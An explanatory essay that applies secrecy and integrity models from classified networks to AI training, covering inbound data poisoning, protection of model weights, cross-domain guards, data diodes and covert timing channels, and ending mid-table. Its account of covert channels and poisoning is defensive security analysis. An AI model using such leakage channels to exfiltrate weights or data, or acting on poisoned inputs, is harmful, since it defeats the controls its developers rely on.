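# Transfer rules for AI training: can the procedures of classified networks govern training data coming in and model weights going out?

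## Secrecy rules, integrity rules and the stages of AI training

Governments keep classified information on separate computer networks. Moving a file up, from a less protected network (the low side) to a more protected one (the high side), is fairly easy, but moving one down requires a review. The theory behind this asymmetry dates from the 1970s, when researchers wrote mathematical rules for military computers. People who worry about the theft of large AI models now borrow from the practices that developed around that theory.

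An AI developer also moves data in both directions. It brings in trillions of words, many of them from the open internet, and produces the model's weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights, together with the model's architecture and code, are enough to run it. They fit in a file that the developer may want nobody to copy. A classified network would put the stricter check on outgoing files. But anyone can publish a web page, including someone who wants to plant material that makes the finished model misbehave (data poisoning), and a rule that lets incoming files through freely does not prevent that.

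Confidentiality and integrity are separate aims, each with its own theory. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to read it. Integrity means protecting data, or a whole system, from unauthorised or untrustworthy change.

### Secrecy: the Bell-LaPadula rules

The standard theory of confidentiality comes from *Secure Computer Systems* (Bell and LaPadula, 1973), written at MITRE, a US research corporation. Its general model of a secure computer has subjects, which are running programs, and objects, which are files and other containers of information. Each subject and object has a label. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) presents the same rules in much simpler notation.

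A label has two parts. One is a level from an ordered list: Unclassified, Confidential, Secret, Top Secret. The other is a set of categories, each standing for a project or a subject area. One label *dominates* another when its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's:

(l₁, C₁) ≥ (l₂, C₂) exactly when l₁ ≥ l₂ and C₁ ⊇ C₂

So Top Secret with category A dominates Secret with category A. Top Secret with category A and Secret with category B are incomparable, meaning that neither dominates the other, so a high clearance on one project gives no access to another. A document that combines material from both needs the label Top Secret with A and B. In practice, organisations use few of the possible labels. Sandhu describes a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allowed 1,024 labels, of which 21 were in use.

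Write λ(x) for the label of x. The Bell-LaPadula rules are then:

- **Simple security property:** subject s may read object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- **Star property:** subject s may write object o only if λ(o) ≥ λ(s).

The usual shorthand is "no read up, no write down". Besides meeting these rules, a program needs whatever ordinary permissions the file's owner has set.

The ban on reading up needs little defence, but the ban on writing down is odder, since people with secret clearances write unclassified memos all the time. Sandhu explains it with an example. Tom lets Dick read a private file that he does not want Harry to see. Dick is loyal, but he uses a text editor that Harry wrote, and the editor secretly copies whatever Dick opens into a new file that Harry can read. If Tom and Dick hold Secret clearances and Harry does not, the star property stops the leak, because an editor running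 at Secret cannot write anything that Harry's Unclassified programs can open. The rule therefore restricts programs rather than people. Dick can still write an unclassified memo, but he has to log in at the Unclassified level, where the editor cannot read secrets.

The asymmetry between up and down falls out in one line. To copy file a into file b, some program s must read a and write b, so the rules require

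λ(a) ≤ λ(s) ≤ λ(b)

and the destination must dominate the source. For a low-to-high transfer this is easy to satisfy. A program on the high side can read down, or a program on the low side can write up without seeing what it writes to, and in neither case does the model call for anyone's approval. For a high-to-low transfer no value of λ(s) works, whatever the clearance of the person at the keyboard.

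Organisations do have to move information from higher to lower levels, and the model allows this through an exemption. As Rushby (1986) restates it in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, some set T of subjects counts as *trusted*, and the star property binds only the subjects outside T. A trusted subject still may not read above its own clearance, but it may write down, on the assumption that it will put information only into containers with the right label. The model has no rule for how it should decide what is fit to write down, so everything hard about declassification (the authorised decision to lower a confidentiality label so that information can leave) falls under the exemption. Sandhu reaches much the same conclusion mathematically. The theory assumes that if information may flow from A to B and from B to C, then it may flow from A to C directly. A policy that lets information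 pass from high to low only through a program that sanitises it breaks this assumption, and designers typically handle such cases as exceptions to the scheme.

Some early enthusiasm for the model rested on its "Basic Security Theorem". In 1985, McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* showed that the theorem was weak support. McLean reversed the star property, so that programs could copy secrets into unclassified files, and proved the same theorem for the reversed model. The theorem establishes only that a system that starts out obeying its rules, and never takes a step that breaks them, will continue to obey them. It doesn't establish that the rules are the right ones, which remains an open question for anyone who wants to apply them to a new kind of secret.

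The model also covers less than the practice people associate with it. It concerns programs and files inside a computer system. Bell and LaPadula wrote in 1976, in a passage that Rushby quotes, that they expected "protection of information containers rather than of the information itself". The model does not cover covert channels, which are paths that nobody designed for communication. For example, a Secret program can grab and release memory in a pattern that an Unclassified program can detect. Sandhu puts the possible rate at several million bits per second where nobody has worked to reduce it. The model also leaves out discs, reviewers and signatures. People built the procedures by which agencies move files between networks, and the guards and data diodes at the boundary, around the model's rules.

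### Integrity: the Biba rules

Sandhu points out that the star property lets an Unclassified program write to a Secret file, so the program can damage a file it cannot read. Some systems prevent this by letting programs write only at their own level. A less obvious form of the weakness remains, because a Secret program may still read an Unclassified file and act on its contents, even if they are false.

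To address this problem, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed a second kind of label, which grades information by the damage that tampering with it could do. His example was a database of transport routes, whose requirements for reading and changing the data can't both be expressed by a single security level. Many harmless programs need to read the database, so it should be open to nearly everyone. Permission to change it should be limited to very few, because logistics programs will depend on it in a national emergency.

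Write ω(x) for the integrity label of x. Biba's strict policy is:

- Subject s may read object o only if ω(o) ≥ ω(s).
- Subject s may write object o only if ω(s) ≥ ω(o).

These are the Bell-LaPadula rules with every inequality reversed. Copying a into b requires ω(a) ≥ ω(s) ≥ ω(b), so data can move only from more trusted places to less trusted ones. Sandhu argues that the two models are not fundamentally different. A system that enforces one set of rules will enforce the other if one lattice of labels is turned upside down.

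The strict policy is expensive, because a high-integrity program can hardly read anything from the outside world. Biba also described a softer one, the *low-water mark*. Here a program may read whatever it likes, but each time it reads something less trusted than itself, its own integrity label drops to match:

new ω(s) = min(ω(s), ω(o))

Once a program's label has dropped, the program can write only to objects at or below the new level. The label cannot rise again while the program runs. A program that starts at the highest level and opens one lower-integrity file may no longer be able to write the files it needs to finish its job, and the only remedy is to restart it. Biba thought this behaviour rather disagreeable in practice. In another variant, the label of the modified file drops too. This doesn't prevent damage, but it does make it visible. The low-water mark is awkward for AI because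 a training run reads an enormous quantity of low-integrity text before it writes its most important file, the model weights.

Data can get a higher integrity label only if somebody checks it and authorises the change, a step known as endorsement. Endorsement is the counterpart of declassification, and the strict rules contain no more guidance on doing it well than on declassifying well.

### One transfer, opposite answers

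Suppose a lab has an office network connected to the internet and a separate training network. Material on the office network is Unclassified and of low integrity, while material on the training network is Secret and of high integrity. An engineer wants to copy a file of scraped web pages from the office network to the training network.

Bell-LaPadula allows any ordinary copying program to move training data from the Unclassified office network to the Secret training network, because Secret dominates Unclassified. Biba's strict policy allows no program to make that copy, because the source is less trustworthy than the destination. When the engineer copies the finished weights back to the office network, Biba's rules permit it, since trusted data is moving to a less trusted place. Bell-LaPadula forbids that copy to everything except a trusted subject.

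A lab that wanted to protect both confidentiality and integrity would need a separate label for each. Sandhu shows that if one label serves for both, the combined rules let each program read and write only at its own level, so no data can move between levels. With two independent labels, both sets of rules can coexist, and vendors have built operating systems, databases and network products for the military this way. Data can then be copied only to a destination whose confidentiality level is at least as high as the source's and whose integrity level is no higher.

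Bringing in the web pages still breaks the integrity rules, and sending out the weights still breaks the secrecy rules, so a lab that applied both sets of rules would need an authorised exception for each of its two most basic transfers. Such exceptions are normal. Sandhu describes a design by Lipner for ordinary commercial data processing that used both kinds of label, and it also had to let some system programs write data to a lower secrecy level. But the people who grant exceptions need a reliable way to check what they let through.

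### What crosses the boundary at each stage

The balance between the two dangers shifts as a model moves from raw text to a product.

During **data collection**, nearly all transfers are inbound. RAND's study of how to protect weights (2024) notes that developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over it. A thief would therefore get little that a rival could not gather too, but an attacker could tamper with much of the data.

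In **pretraining**, the lab develops the model's weights by training it to predict the next piece of text. The weights become worth stealing at this stage because a thief would avoid the cost of training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The thief would still need the computing power to run the model, whose cost RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the architecture, which might be inferable from the weights.

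**Post-training** then shapes the model's behaviour with example answers, ratings and tasks that a program can score. New data keeps arriving after the weights have become valuable, so the controls on incoming data and outgoing weights have to operate at the same time.

The next stage is **internal use**, when staff, and AI agents working for them, use the model for code and experiments. Prompts, documents and software go in, and outputs come out. The outputs are themselves sensitive, because an outsider with enough of them can train an imitation of the model.

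**Serving** means answering customers' requests, usually through a programming interface on the internet. The weights stay where they are while requests come in and responses go out. RAND treats the need to keep a model constantly online as a hard constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate it.

The last stage, which many models never reach, is **release of the weights** for anyone to download. In Bell-LaPadula terms, this is a high-to-low transfer of the entire secret, and it cannot be undone. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they are public. RAND reasonably leaves such models out of its study, because guarding particular copies no longer has any value.

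### RAND's security levels and the SL5 Standard

RAND's study also supplied the scale that most discussion of AI security now uses. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and set out five target security levels for developers, SL1 to SL5. SL3 should keep out criminal syndicates, while SL4 and SL5 are for state-backed attackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that both companies stood at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to the company's internal systems. But in its own risk report of August, Anthropic had put state attackers who use novel chains of software flaws outside the scope of its current safeguards.

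RAND's security-level (SL) scale measures protection against theft of model weights. RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity also matters, but left it out of the study. A lab could therefore, in principle, reach SL5 and still train on poisoned data.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* covers both. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants labs to have the option of reaching level 5 by 2028 or 2029. It is a preliminary draft of additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people, expertise years ahead of anything public, and up to $1 billion to spend. Its main use case is a lab close to automating its own AI research, where the model's value comes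 more from internal use than from customers.

The draft's main safeguard for outgoing transfers is physical. Systems that handle the weights directly sit in an isolated Weight Enclave, and a hardware limit on outbound bandwidth is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Outside data waits in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for adversarial content, but Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available screening methods are insufficient against a sophisticated adversary.

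## How classified networks move files up and down

Agencies have built procedures for the downward transfers that the Bell-LaPadula rules leave to trusted subjects, and they also check files moving up. The details vary by country and department, but the main steps are similar enough to illustrate by following one document.

Suppose an analyst on a Secret network needs the manual for a radar set. The manufacturer has emailed it to her account on the unclassified office network as a 40-page Word file with diagrams. After reading it alongside some secret reports, she wants to send the manufacturer a two-page list of faults. The manual has to move up from the unclassified network (the low side) to the Secret network (the high side), and the list has to move down.

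### The manual goes up

The analyst starts with a request that names the file, the destination and the reason. This should catch unnecessary transfers and files too sensitive for the receiving network. It also ties a named person to the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026), part of the security manual for Australian government systems, hold human users accountable for every transfer they perform, because a careless one can bring in malicious code or put data on a system not authorized to hold it.

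A malware scan comes next. The Australian rules require a search for malicious content and for active content, which is anything in a file that can run, such as a macro in a Word document. A file that fails is quarantined until somebody reviews it and decides whether to release it. Scanners are best at recognising attacks that someone has seen before. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, also points out that scanners cannot verify complex file types, and that a scanner on an isolated network needs regular updates, which also have to be brought in from outside.

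Conversion to a simpler format protects against attacks that no scanner recognises. The program that opens a Word file has to interpret fonts, links, pictures and embedded objects, and a mistake anywhere in that program can let a specially built file take over the computer. So a converter on the low side opens the manual and writes out only plain text and simple images. A separate checker then confirms that the output is well formed before any high-side program opens it. According to the brochure, the UK's original pattern for importing data likewise turns complex files into simple ones, verifies their syntax and meaning, and blocks active code. The attack may well compromise the converter, which has to open the dangerous file. But the checker accepts only the simple format, so it can be a small program with few mistakes. The analyst gets the manual's text and pictures, but no working links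 or editable diagrams.

The file then crosses the boundary. In the oldest method, somebody burns it to a disc, carries the disc across the room and loads it on a high-side machine. *Strategies for Transporting Data Between Classified and Unclassified Networks* (Arnold, 2016), a US Army report, described this "swivel-chair" method as slow, insecure and prone to human error, but often the standard one. A data diode, hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, can replace the disc. One popular design is a fibre-optic cable with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. A one-way crossing is meant to stop leaks and does little against an attack inside the file. Malware that gets through can damage the high side, but it can't send anything it finds there back along the same path.

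The last step is to log the transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate wants the log to record who authorised the transfer, what moved, where it came from or went, when, why and how. Staff must verify the whole log at least once a month for Secret and Top Secret systems, and part of it for other systems. They should be able to use the log to catch people who abuse their transfer privileges, and to spot patterns that suggest someone is slipping in malicious code or taking data out.

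None of these steps checks whether the manual is accurate. If the manufacturer, or somebody who had broken into its email, had changed a voltage on page 12, the file would still pass the scan and the conversion, and the wrong voltage would reach the high side. The import checks protect the integrity of the high-side computers much better than that of the information people read on them.

### The list of faults comes down

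The analyst wrote her list on a Secret machine, so it starts with a Secret label however harmless it looks. Somebody who knows the subject has to carry out a classification review, judging whether each statement is secret. "The receiver overheats after six hours" may be fine, but "The receiver overheated on 3 May near the northern border" may reveal where the radar is. The review should catch secrets in the plain meaning of the text. It is harder when the recipient is abroad, because Australia marks some data as releasable only to certain countries, so a file may be fit for one foreign system but not another. These markings work much like the categories in a Bell-LaPadula label.

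The next step is a search for hidden or misfiled content. Logiq, a UK security company, warns that imports and exports present different problems, and for exports it lists comments, tracked changes, embedded objects and other hidden data. A Word file may still contain a sentence that the analyst deleted, and a chart pasted from a spreadsheet may bring the whole spreadsheet with it. The Australian rules require a check for unsuitable protective markings on every manual export, which should catch a document that someone saved in the wrong folder. For exports from Secret and Top Secret systems, they add a keyword search through all the text to find terms, such as project names, that the reviewer overlooked. These searches work well against carelessness but are weak against an insider, who can rephrase a secret or spell it out in the first letters of successive lines.

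A second reviewer makes it harder for a dishonest person to release a file alone, and should catch the first reviewer's mistakes. Official texts differ in how explicitly they require a second reviewer. The Australian rules call for "a trustworthy source" to review and authorise anything that leaves a Secret or Top Secret system, and suggest the chief information security officer or a delegate for this role. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, also requires a trusted source to approve every transfer to a less classified system. An older US manual, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Protecting Sensitive Compartmented Information Within Information Systems*, applied the same principle to the staff who run intelligence systems. It let one person fill several security roles, but at the working level nobody could be both an implementer and an examiner.

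The release authority then makes the formal decision to declassify and, under the Australian rules, signs the file digitally. A digital signature is a number computed from a secret key and the exact contents of the file, so changing a single character makes it invalid. Someone validates the signature at the boundary before the file leaves. This catches changes made after approval, such as a page added by malware. The authority can be a system instead of a human reader. In a control that the Australian Signals Directorate revised in September 2026, trustworthy sources are "people and systems" that the chief information security officer has verified and authorised.

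The transfer is logged here too. A monthly check of the log can reveal patterns that a review of a single transfer cannot, such as one person sending out a small, innocent-looking file every day.

All this takes time, and security officers have little reason to approve a transfer. Arnold reports anecdotal evidence that when they are unsure, they hold back material that is probably unclassified. An officer may face an inquiry for releasing a secret but risks little more than an analyst's annoyance for blocking a harmless fault list.

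### Which rules are current, and what they ask of imports

Current official guidance requires checks in both directions and on some points is stricter about imports. In the Australian rules, the scanning and quarantine requirements for imports apply to every government system, including unclassified ones, while exports need prior review and a signature only on Secret and Top Secret systems.

The general American rule is control AC-4 in NIST SP 800-53, now in its fifth revision. Its core requirement, which STIG Viewer's *Information Flow Enforcement* reproduces, is that an organisation must enforce "approved authorizations for controlling the flow of information" within a system and between connected systems. The requirement treats imports and exports alike. The methods NIST suggests include one-way hardware, trustworthy mechanisms for changing labels, and, for imports, a check on write permissions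 before a system accepts information from another security domain. Thirty optional enhancements mostly concern links between classified networks, and NIST notes that ordinary commercial products generally lack these capabilities.

More specific American policy covers *cross-domain solutions*, which are controlled connections between networks with different security levels or policies. According to Adam's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2024), Department of Defense Instruction 8540.01 governs how the military authorises and deploys them, and a presidential memorandum of January 2022 confirmed the authority of a National Security Agency (NSA) office over them across the government. The office's security requirements are called Raise the Bar. They apply to every cross-domain solution that protects US classified information and to every one sold for export, according to NSA's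 *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. Adam listed version 4.1, dated July 2022, as the baseline in February 2024 and said that the office revises the requirements every year, so a later version has probably replaced it. NSA distributes the detailed text only on government networks. Adam says that products that transfer data filter it to remove malicious content as well as to reduce accidental releases, so the American scheme also guards against harmful imports.

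Britain is replacing its guidance on moving data between networks. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) developed one standard pattern for importing information from an untrusted source without also importing malware, and another for exporting information without releasing more than intended. It also had 13 security principles for cross-domain products. UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security* describes each principle as naming a protection against a particular type of attack. In May 2026, NCSC published new guidance. Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026) reports that six design principles replace the original 13 for any new architecture, and that template patterns for data transfer will follow. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the original import and export patterns are being phased out and that their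 replacements will be released gradually.

In the British revision, NCSC also now treats a transfer as a pipeline, a sequence of functions that each build some confidence in the data. Its introduction, reprinted in Cyber Exchange's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), rejects the idea that a single appliance between two networks can remove all risk. The manual's process, from scan to conversion to checker, is a small pipeline. NCSC aims the guidance beyond defence and intelligence, at any organisation that expects targeted attacks and would suffer greatly from a successful one. NCSC assumes attackers can find or buy unknown software flaws and chain several attacks together.

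### Guards

Human review cannot keep up with thousands of messages an hour. A guard is a device or procedure that inspects data at the boundary and allows or blocks its transfer. SANS, a security training institute, distinguishes guards that run automatically from those that need a person to read the material before release. Automatic guards work best with rigid formats. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists fixed-format messages between government and military systems among the typical uses of cross-domain products. For example, a position report might consist of a unit number, a latitude, a longitude and a time, and a guard can check that each field holds a permitted value and that the message contains nothing else. No comparable test exists for an analyst's prose, because two sentences that are harmless separately may reveal a secret together.

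A guard resembles a firewall, but a firewall normally connects networks at the same security level. According to Arnold, guards also filter application content more strongly, must meet higher assurance standards, and go through more testing. The testing is a large part of the expense. US agencies can deploy only products on the NSA's approved list, and Adam estimates that developing a new guard takes two to five years or more and costs millions of dollars. Laboratory tests follow, and once installed, the guard needs further tests on site, regular patches, and a new accreditation every year.

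Evaluators still approve upward transfers more readily than downward ones. Arnold describes Radiant Mercury, a guard widely used in the US military that can pass properly marked data both up and down. The Army's intelligence command appeared to have certified it only for upward transfers, and Arnold expected certification for downward transfers to be difficult but possible.

### The acknowledgement problem

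When the manual went up through the diode, nobody on the low side learned whether it had arrived. On ordinary networks, the receiving computer acknowledges each piece of a file, and the sender resends any piece that isn't acknowledged. TCP, the protocol that carries most web pages and email, works this way. But when a file moves up to a more classified network, each acknowledgement would be a message from high to low.

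An acknowledgement that contains no text and looks normal on inspection can still leak secret data through its timing. Malware that controls when the high side sends acknowledgements could send each one after a wait of either 10 or 20 milliseconds, and an accomplice on the low side could read a short wait as 0 and a long wait as 1. If both waits are equally common, the average is 15 milliseconds, which leaks about 67 bits per second.

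A data diode solves the problem by allowing no replies. Many programs cannot send data until the other end responds, so designers place a proxy, a stand-in computer, on each side. The low-side proxy responds to the sender as if it were the destination, then sends the data across the diode using a protocol that needs no reply, usually UDP. The high-side proxy opens an ordinary two-way connection to the real recipient. The acknowledgement the sender receives confirms only that the low-side proxy has the file.

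Whatever the receiver misses is lost, so senders usually transmit everything several times. If a one-gigabyte file travels as a million packets, and each packet has a one in ten thousand chance of going missing, a single transmission loses about a hundred packets. If the sender transmits the file three times and the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies of a given packet is one in a trillion, and the file will almost certainly arrive whole. But losses are often not independent. If the receiving computer is down for an hour, it misses every copy sent in that hour. Arnold therefore says that the receiving end must always be available, and that repeat transmissions, extra diodes and extra receivers make errors less likely but do not guarantee delivery.

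A diode that points up also can't carry the fault list down. Arnold suggests a second diode pointing the other way, so that data enters and leaves at separate points that staff can control tightly. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor's brochure, likewise recommends separate flows for import and export, each with hardware that enforces its direction. If acknowledgements return through the second diode, however, they close the loop again and the timing trick works as before, so the downward path needs its own guard.

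Myong Kang and Ira Moskowitz, of the US Naval Research Laboratory, looked for a compromise in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (1993). Their Pump is a trusted device, with a buffer, between the two networks. It stores each message from the low side and delivers it to the high side. It keeps its copy until the high side acknowledges receipt, and records how long the acknowledgement took. The Pump, rather than the high side, sends the acknowledgement to the low side.

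The difficult part is choosing when to send it. If the Pump acknowledged every message at once, a fast sender would fill the buffer whenever the high side was slow. The sender would then have to wait until the high side took a message out, and malware could signal by making it wait or not. The low side therefore has to slow down to roughly the pace of the high side, which means that it has to learn something about that pace. The Pump gives it a blurred version. It waits for a random time whose average is the mean of the high side's last *m* response times:

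average delay = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) / m

A change in one response time now moves the average by only 1/*m* of that change. In the earlier example with *m* = 30, malware that delays one response by an extra 10 milliseconds shifts the average by a third of a millisecond, which the random delays hide. To send a clear signal, the malware would have to keep responses fast or slow for about 30 messages. Such a crude code carries roughly 2 bits per second, down from 67, before counting the errors that the random delays add. A larger *m* reduces the leakage further, but the Pump then takes longer to adjust when the high side's actual speed changes. Kang and Moskowitz accept some leakage in exchange for reliable delivery, and their analysis shows how to limit the rate of leakage.

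The cross-domain products that Adam says are deployed in the largest numbers also have a small downward flow. They let a person at a high-side desk view a low-side computer. Video goes up to the desk, but keystrokes and mouse movements go down, and malware that controlled their timing could use them in the same way as the acknowledgements.

### Covert channels and the Orange Book

The timed acknowledgements are a *covert timing channel*, in which one program signals to another by varying the timing of its actions. In a *covert storage channel*, the first program changes something the second can observe, such as the amount of free disc space. Designers can slow such channels by adding noise or delays, but they can seldom remove them all, because programs that share a machine or a link affect one another. Someone therefore had to decide how much leakage to allow in a secure system.

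The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), known as the Orange Book, classed covert channels faster than 100 bits per second as high-bandwidth. Many older computer terminals ran at about that speed, and a computer can hardly be called secure if its secrets can leak as fast as a terminal can print them. Channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, given the burden of removing them. The Orange Book also recommended that systems be able to audit the use of any channel that might exceed one bit every ten seconds, so that administrators could detect leaks they couldn't prevent.

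These limits protect large secrets better than small ones. The analyst's two pages hold about 5,000 characters, or 40,000 bits, and would take almost seven minutes to leak at 100 bits per second or eleven hours at 1 bit per second. A modern encryption key has only 256 bits. It would leak in a little over four minutes at 1 bit per second, which the Orange Book treated as tolerable, and in 43 minutes at the auditing threshold. Although the key is small, a thief who has it can read every file it encrypts.

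*Diodes*, from New Zealand's GCSB, recommends monitoring the volume of data that crosses a diode, because a sudden change may indicate malicious activity. This is a sensible way to detect someone copying a database, but a 256-bit leak would be too small to stand out from ordinary traffic. Large secrets are much easier to protect because they take longer to leak. A one-gigabyte database would take about two and a half years at 100 bits per second, and about 250 years at 1 bit per second.

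## Why nuclear plants and other industrial systems reverse the direction

The control computers of a nuclear plant read temperatures and pressures and send commands to valves and pumps. The readings are not very secret, and office staff need some of them to plan maintenance. But a false command could damage the plant and hurt people. Operators therefore let data leave the control network fairly freely and let almost nothing in. The control network is the high side because it is more protected than the office network, so here data moves more easily from high to low.

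### Biba's rules with the control system at the top

Biba's integrity rules give this result if the control system has the highest label. Suppose the control network has integrity level 4 and the office network has level 2. A program s that copies a temperature log out to the office must satisfy

4 ≥ ω(s) ≥ 2

and any program at level 2, 3 or 4 will do. A program that copies a file of valve settings from the office to the control network must satisfy

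2 ≥ ω(s) ≥ 4

which is impossible. The Bell-LaPadula rules have no effect here. If the readings are not secret, both networks can have the same confidentiality label, and those rules then allow copying in either direction.

Agencies that write industrial guidance start from accidents rather than lattices of labels, but their guidance comes close to the Biba model. The nearest official parallel is in *La cybersécurité des systèmes industriels* (2025), a guide from ANSSI, France's national cybersecurity agency. The first purpose ANSSI lists for a gateway between industrial zones is to protect the integrity of the higher zones.

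The data diode works here too, with its transmitter on the control network and its receiver on the office side. The lack of acknowledgements matters less than it does for files, because if one temperature reading is lost, another follows a second later. Unlike malware behind an inward diode, malware on the plant's control network can send out what it finds but can't receive commands, so the attacker has to write its instructions in advance.

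### American, French and Australian guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires operators to protect the computers on which a plant's safety, security and emergency functions depend. Its Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to do this. A February 2022 draft of the guide's first revision sets out five nested security levels. Computers that could affect safety or security if compromised belong in Level 4, the most protected. Data may flow from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2, but not back. The NRC prefers that hardware enforce this one-way flow.

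As an exception, the same draft would let a lower-level computer open a connection to a critical computer at a higher level, given a full justification and a risk analysis. This is hard to reconcile with strictly one-way flow, and NRC may have had other boundaries in mind.

NRC announced the finalized revision of the guide in *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). The guide is not binding. Operators may use methods other than those in a regulatory guide if they still satisfy the regulation, according to NRC's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026). The details may change soon, since NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes a proposed second revision, released on June 23.

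Outside the nuclear industry, the general American reference is NIST SP 800-82, the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment. According to Coleman, a vice president at the diode maker Owl Cyber Defense, the guide treats unidirectional gateways, which are diodes with supporting software, as one part of a layered defence for high-risk sites. NRC also treats the diode as only one layer. Its 2022 draft says a diode alone does not give adequate protection, because an attacker can get around it through suppliers, portable devices, wireless links or physical access.

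ANSSI's *Cybersecurity of Industrial Control Systems* (2025) has the most detailed scheme, which sorts industrial systems into four classes by the worst harm that sabotage could do. Sabotage that could kill one person puts a system in class 3, or in class 4 if it could kill several. Other scales cover pollution and economic disruption, and the highest score on any scale decides the class. The scores reflect integrity and availability (whether the system keeps working). They leave out confidentiality, though ANSSI allows particular industries to add it.

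The 2014 version of the scheme also counted how likely an attack was. When an operator improved a system's security, an attack became less likely, so the system's class fell and ANSSI recommended less protection for it. ANSSI now counts only the possible harm.

The classes determine which checks a transfer needs. For data going from a class 3 system to the office network, ANSSI calls for one-way flow, a check that the data comes from an approved source, and a conversion between protocols. Data going the other way needs all of these, plus a malware check on each side and a check that the data may be written at its destination. The destination check can be very specific. With Modbus, a common industrial protocol, a filter can let a message change only one numbered register in a controller.

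ANSSI forbids direct transfers from the office network to class 4 systems, while data may leave those systems through a diode. But ANSSI allows transfers from class 3 to class 4, with checks, so office data could reach a class 4 system in two hops. Like the sanitising programs that Sandhu described, this is an exception to the lattice rules, and it makes sense only if the checks along the way amount to endorsement.

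Australia's latest guidance has a different aim. In Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), which the agency wrote with partners including the American, British and Canadian cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure should be able to disconnect their vital control systems from every other network and keep the service running. Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) had set a target of three months. The newer guide gives the example of a fictional electricity company that isolates itself in five steps:

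1. It cuts off remote workers.
2. It cuts off staff who reach the control systems remotely from elsewhere on site.
3. It cuts the links between the control systems and the office.
4. It cuts the less important links to other control systems, including those of other grid companies.
5. It isolates the vital systems completely.

Full isolation also stops the outgoing readings, so staff must do by hand any work that depended on them. Diodes may keep some data flowing during isolation, but the Australian Signals Directorate tells operators to get expert advice first. A badly installed diode can drop handshakes, the messages two machines exchange to open a connection, and so disrupt the plant.

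### Patches, laptops and Stuxnet

No plant can follow the one-way rule completely. According to ANSSI, industrial systems usually stay in service for more than ten years, and sometimes for 30 or 40. In that time, somebody will need to fix their software and change their settings.

For updates to a computer behind a diode, the NRC draft accepts several different security measures that together ensure the update contains no known malware and isn't altered on its way to the plant. This is endorsement again, and the test is fairly weak. It doesn't cover new malware, and an update can arrive unaltered and still be harmful if an attacker broke into the supplier first. Configuration files are harder to judge, because a wrong pressure limit isn't malware. Like the wrong voltage in the analyst's radar manual, it would pass the scan, and probably only an engineer who knew the plant would notice.

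Maintenance laptops are another way in. An engineer plugs one into a controller to program it or find a fault, and data moves in both directions while the two are connected. The diode on the network cable doesn't affect this connection, so the risk depends on where the laptop has been and whether anything on it came from a less trusted network. The NRC lets operators treat such a laptop as either a critical asset or a portable device, with protections in both cases.

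Stuxnet is the standard example of harm from this kind of transfer. The Australian Signals Directorate describes it as the first malware to target industrial control systems, and in 2010 it damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual account, somebody carried it into the plant on a USB drive, perhaps unknowingly, because the control network had no connection to the internet. In Biba's terms, that person copied a low-integrity file to a high-integrity machine, and no program was in place to block the copy. NRC's draft therefore counts air-gapped machines, which have no network link, as indirectly connected if people carry data to them by hand, and it tells operators to protect a standalone system as diligently as a networked one.

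Disconnecting the network can even make this route more dangerous, because operators depend more on removable drives during a long isolation. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that the machines that scan those drives for malware may stop getting updates, and that the control systems miss patches too. Bringing in patches every week would fix old flaws that an intruder could use, but each delivery also gives an attacker a chance to get something in. How often to bring in patches depends on how well the operator can check them, so a better checking process may do more for security than a stricter ban.

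A one-way link also doesn't remove a plant's dependence on its office computers. In 2021, attackers breached the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company shut down its 8,850-kilometre fuel pipeline as a precaution. Fuel shortages on the US East Coast lasted a week. A reliable one-way barrier might have given the company more confidence to keep pumping, but it could not have replaced any office system that the pipeline needed. The 2026 Australian guide therefore tells operators to find and remove such dependencies, including shared login services, backups and clocks, before a crisis.

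Complete isolation may also become rarer. ANSSI argues that companies' growing need for data from their plants will eventually make an air gap "a utopian concept". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes industrial systems as increasingly connected, partly through remote access. A one-way outward link lets companies collect readings from a plant, but not repair or adjust its equipment remotely.

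### Harm from copying and harm from alteration

Classified networks and power plants have opposite rules because their owners fear different things. Assets can be sorted by whether copying them would do serious harm and whether altering them would.

| | Little harm if altered | Serious harm if altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if copied** | Public website: data can move both ways with ordinary care | Reactor control system: data can leave, but incoming data needs strict checks |
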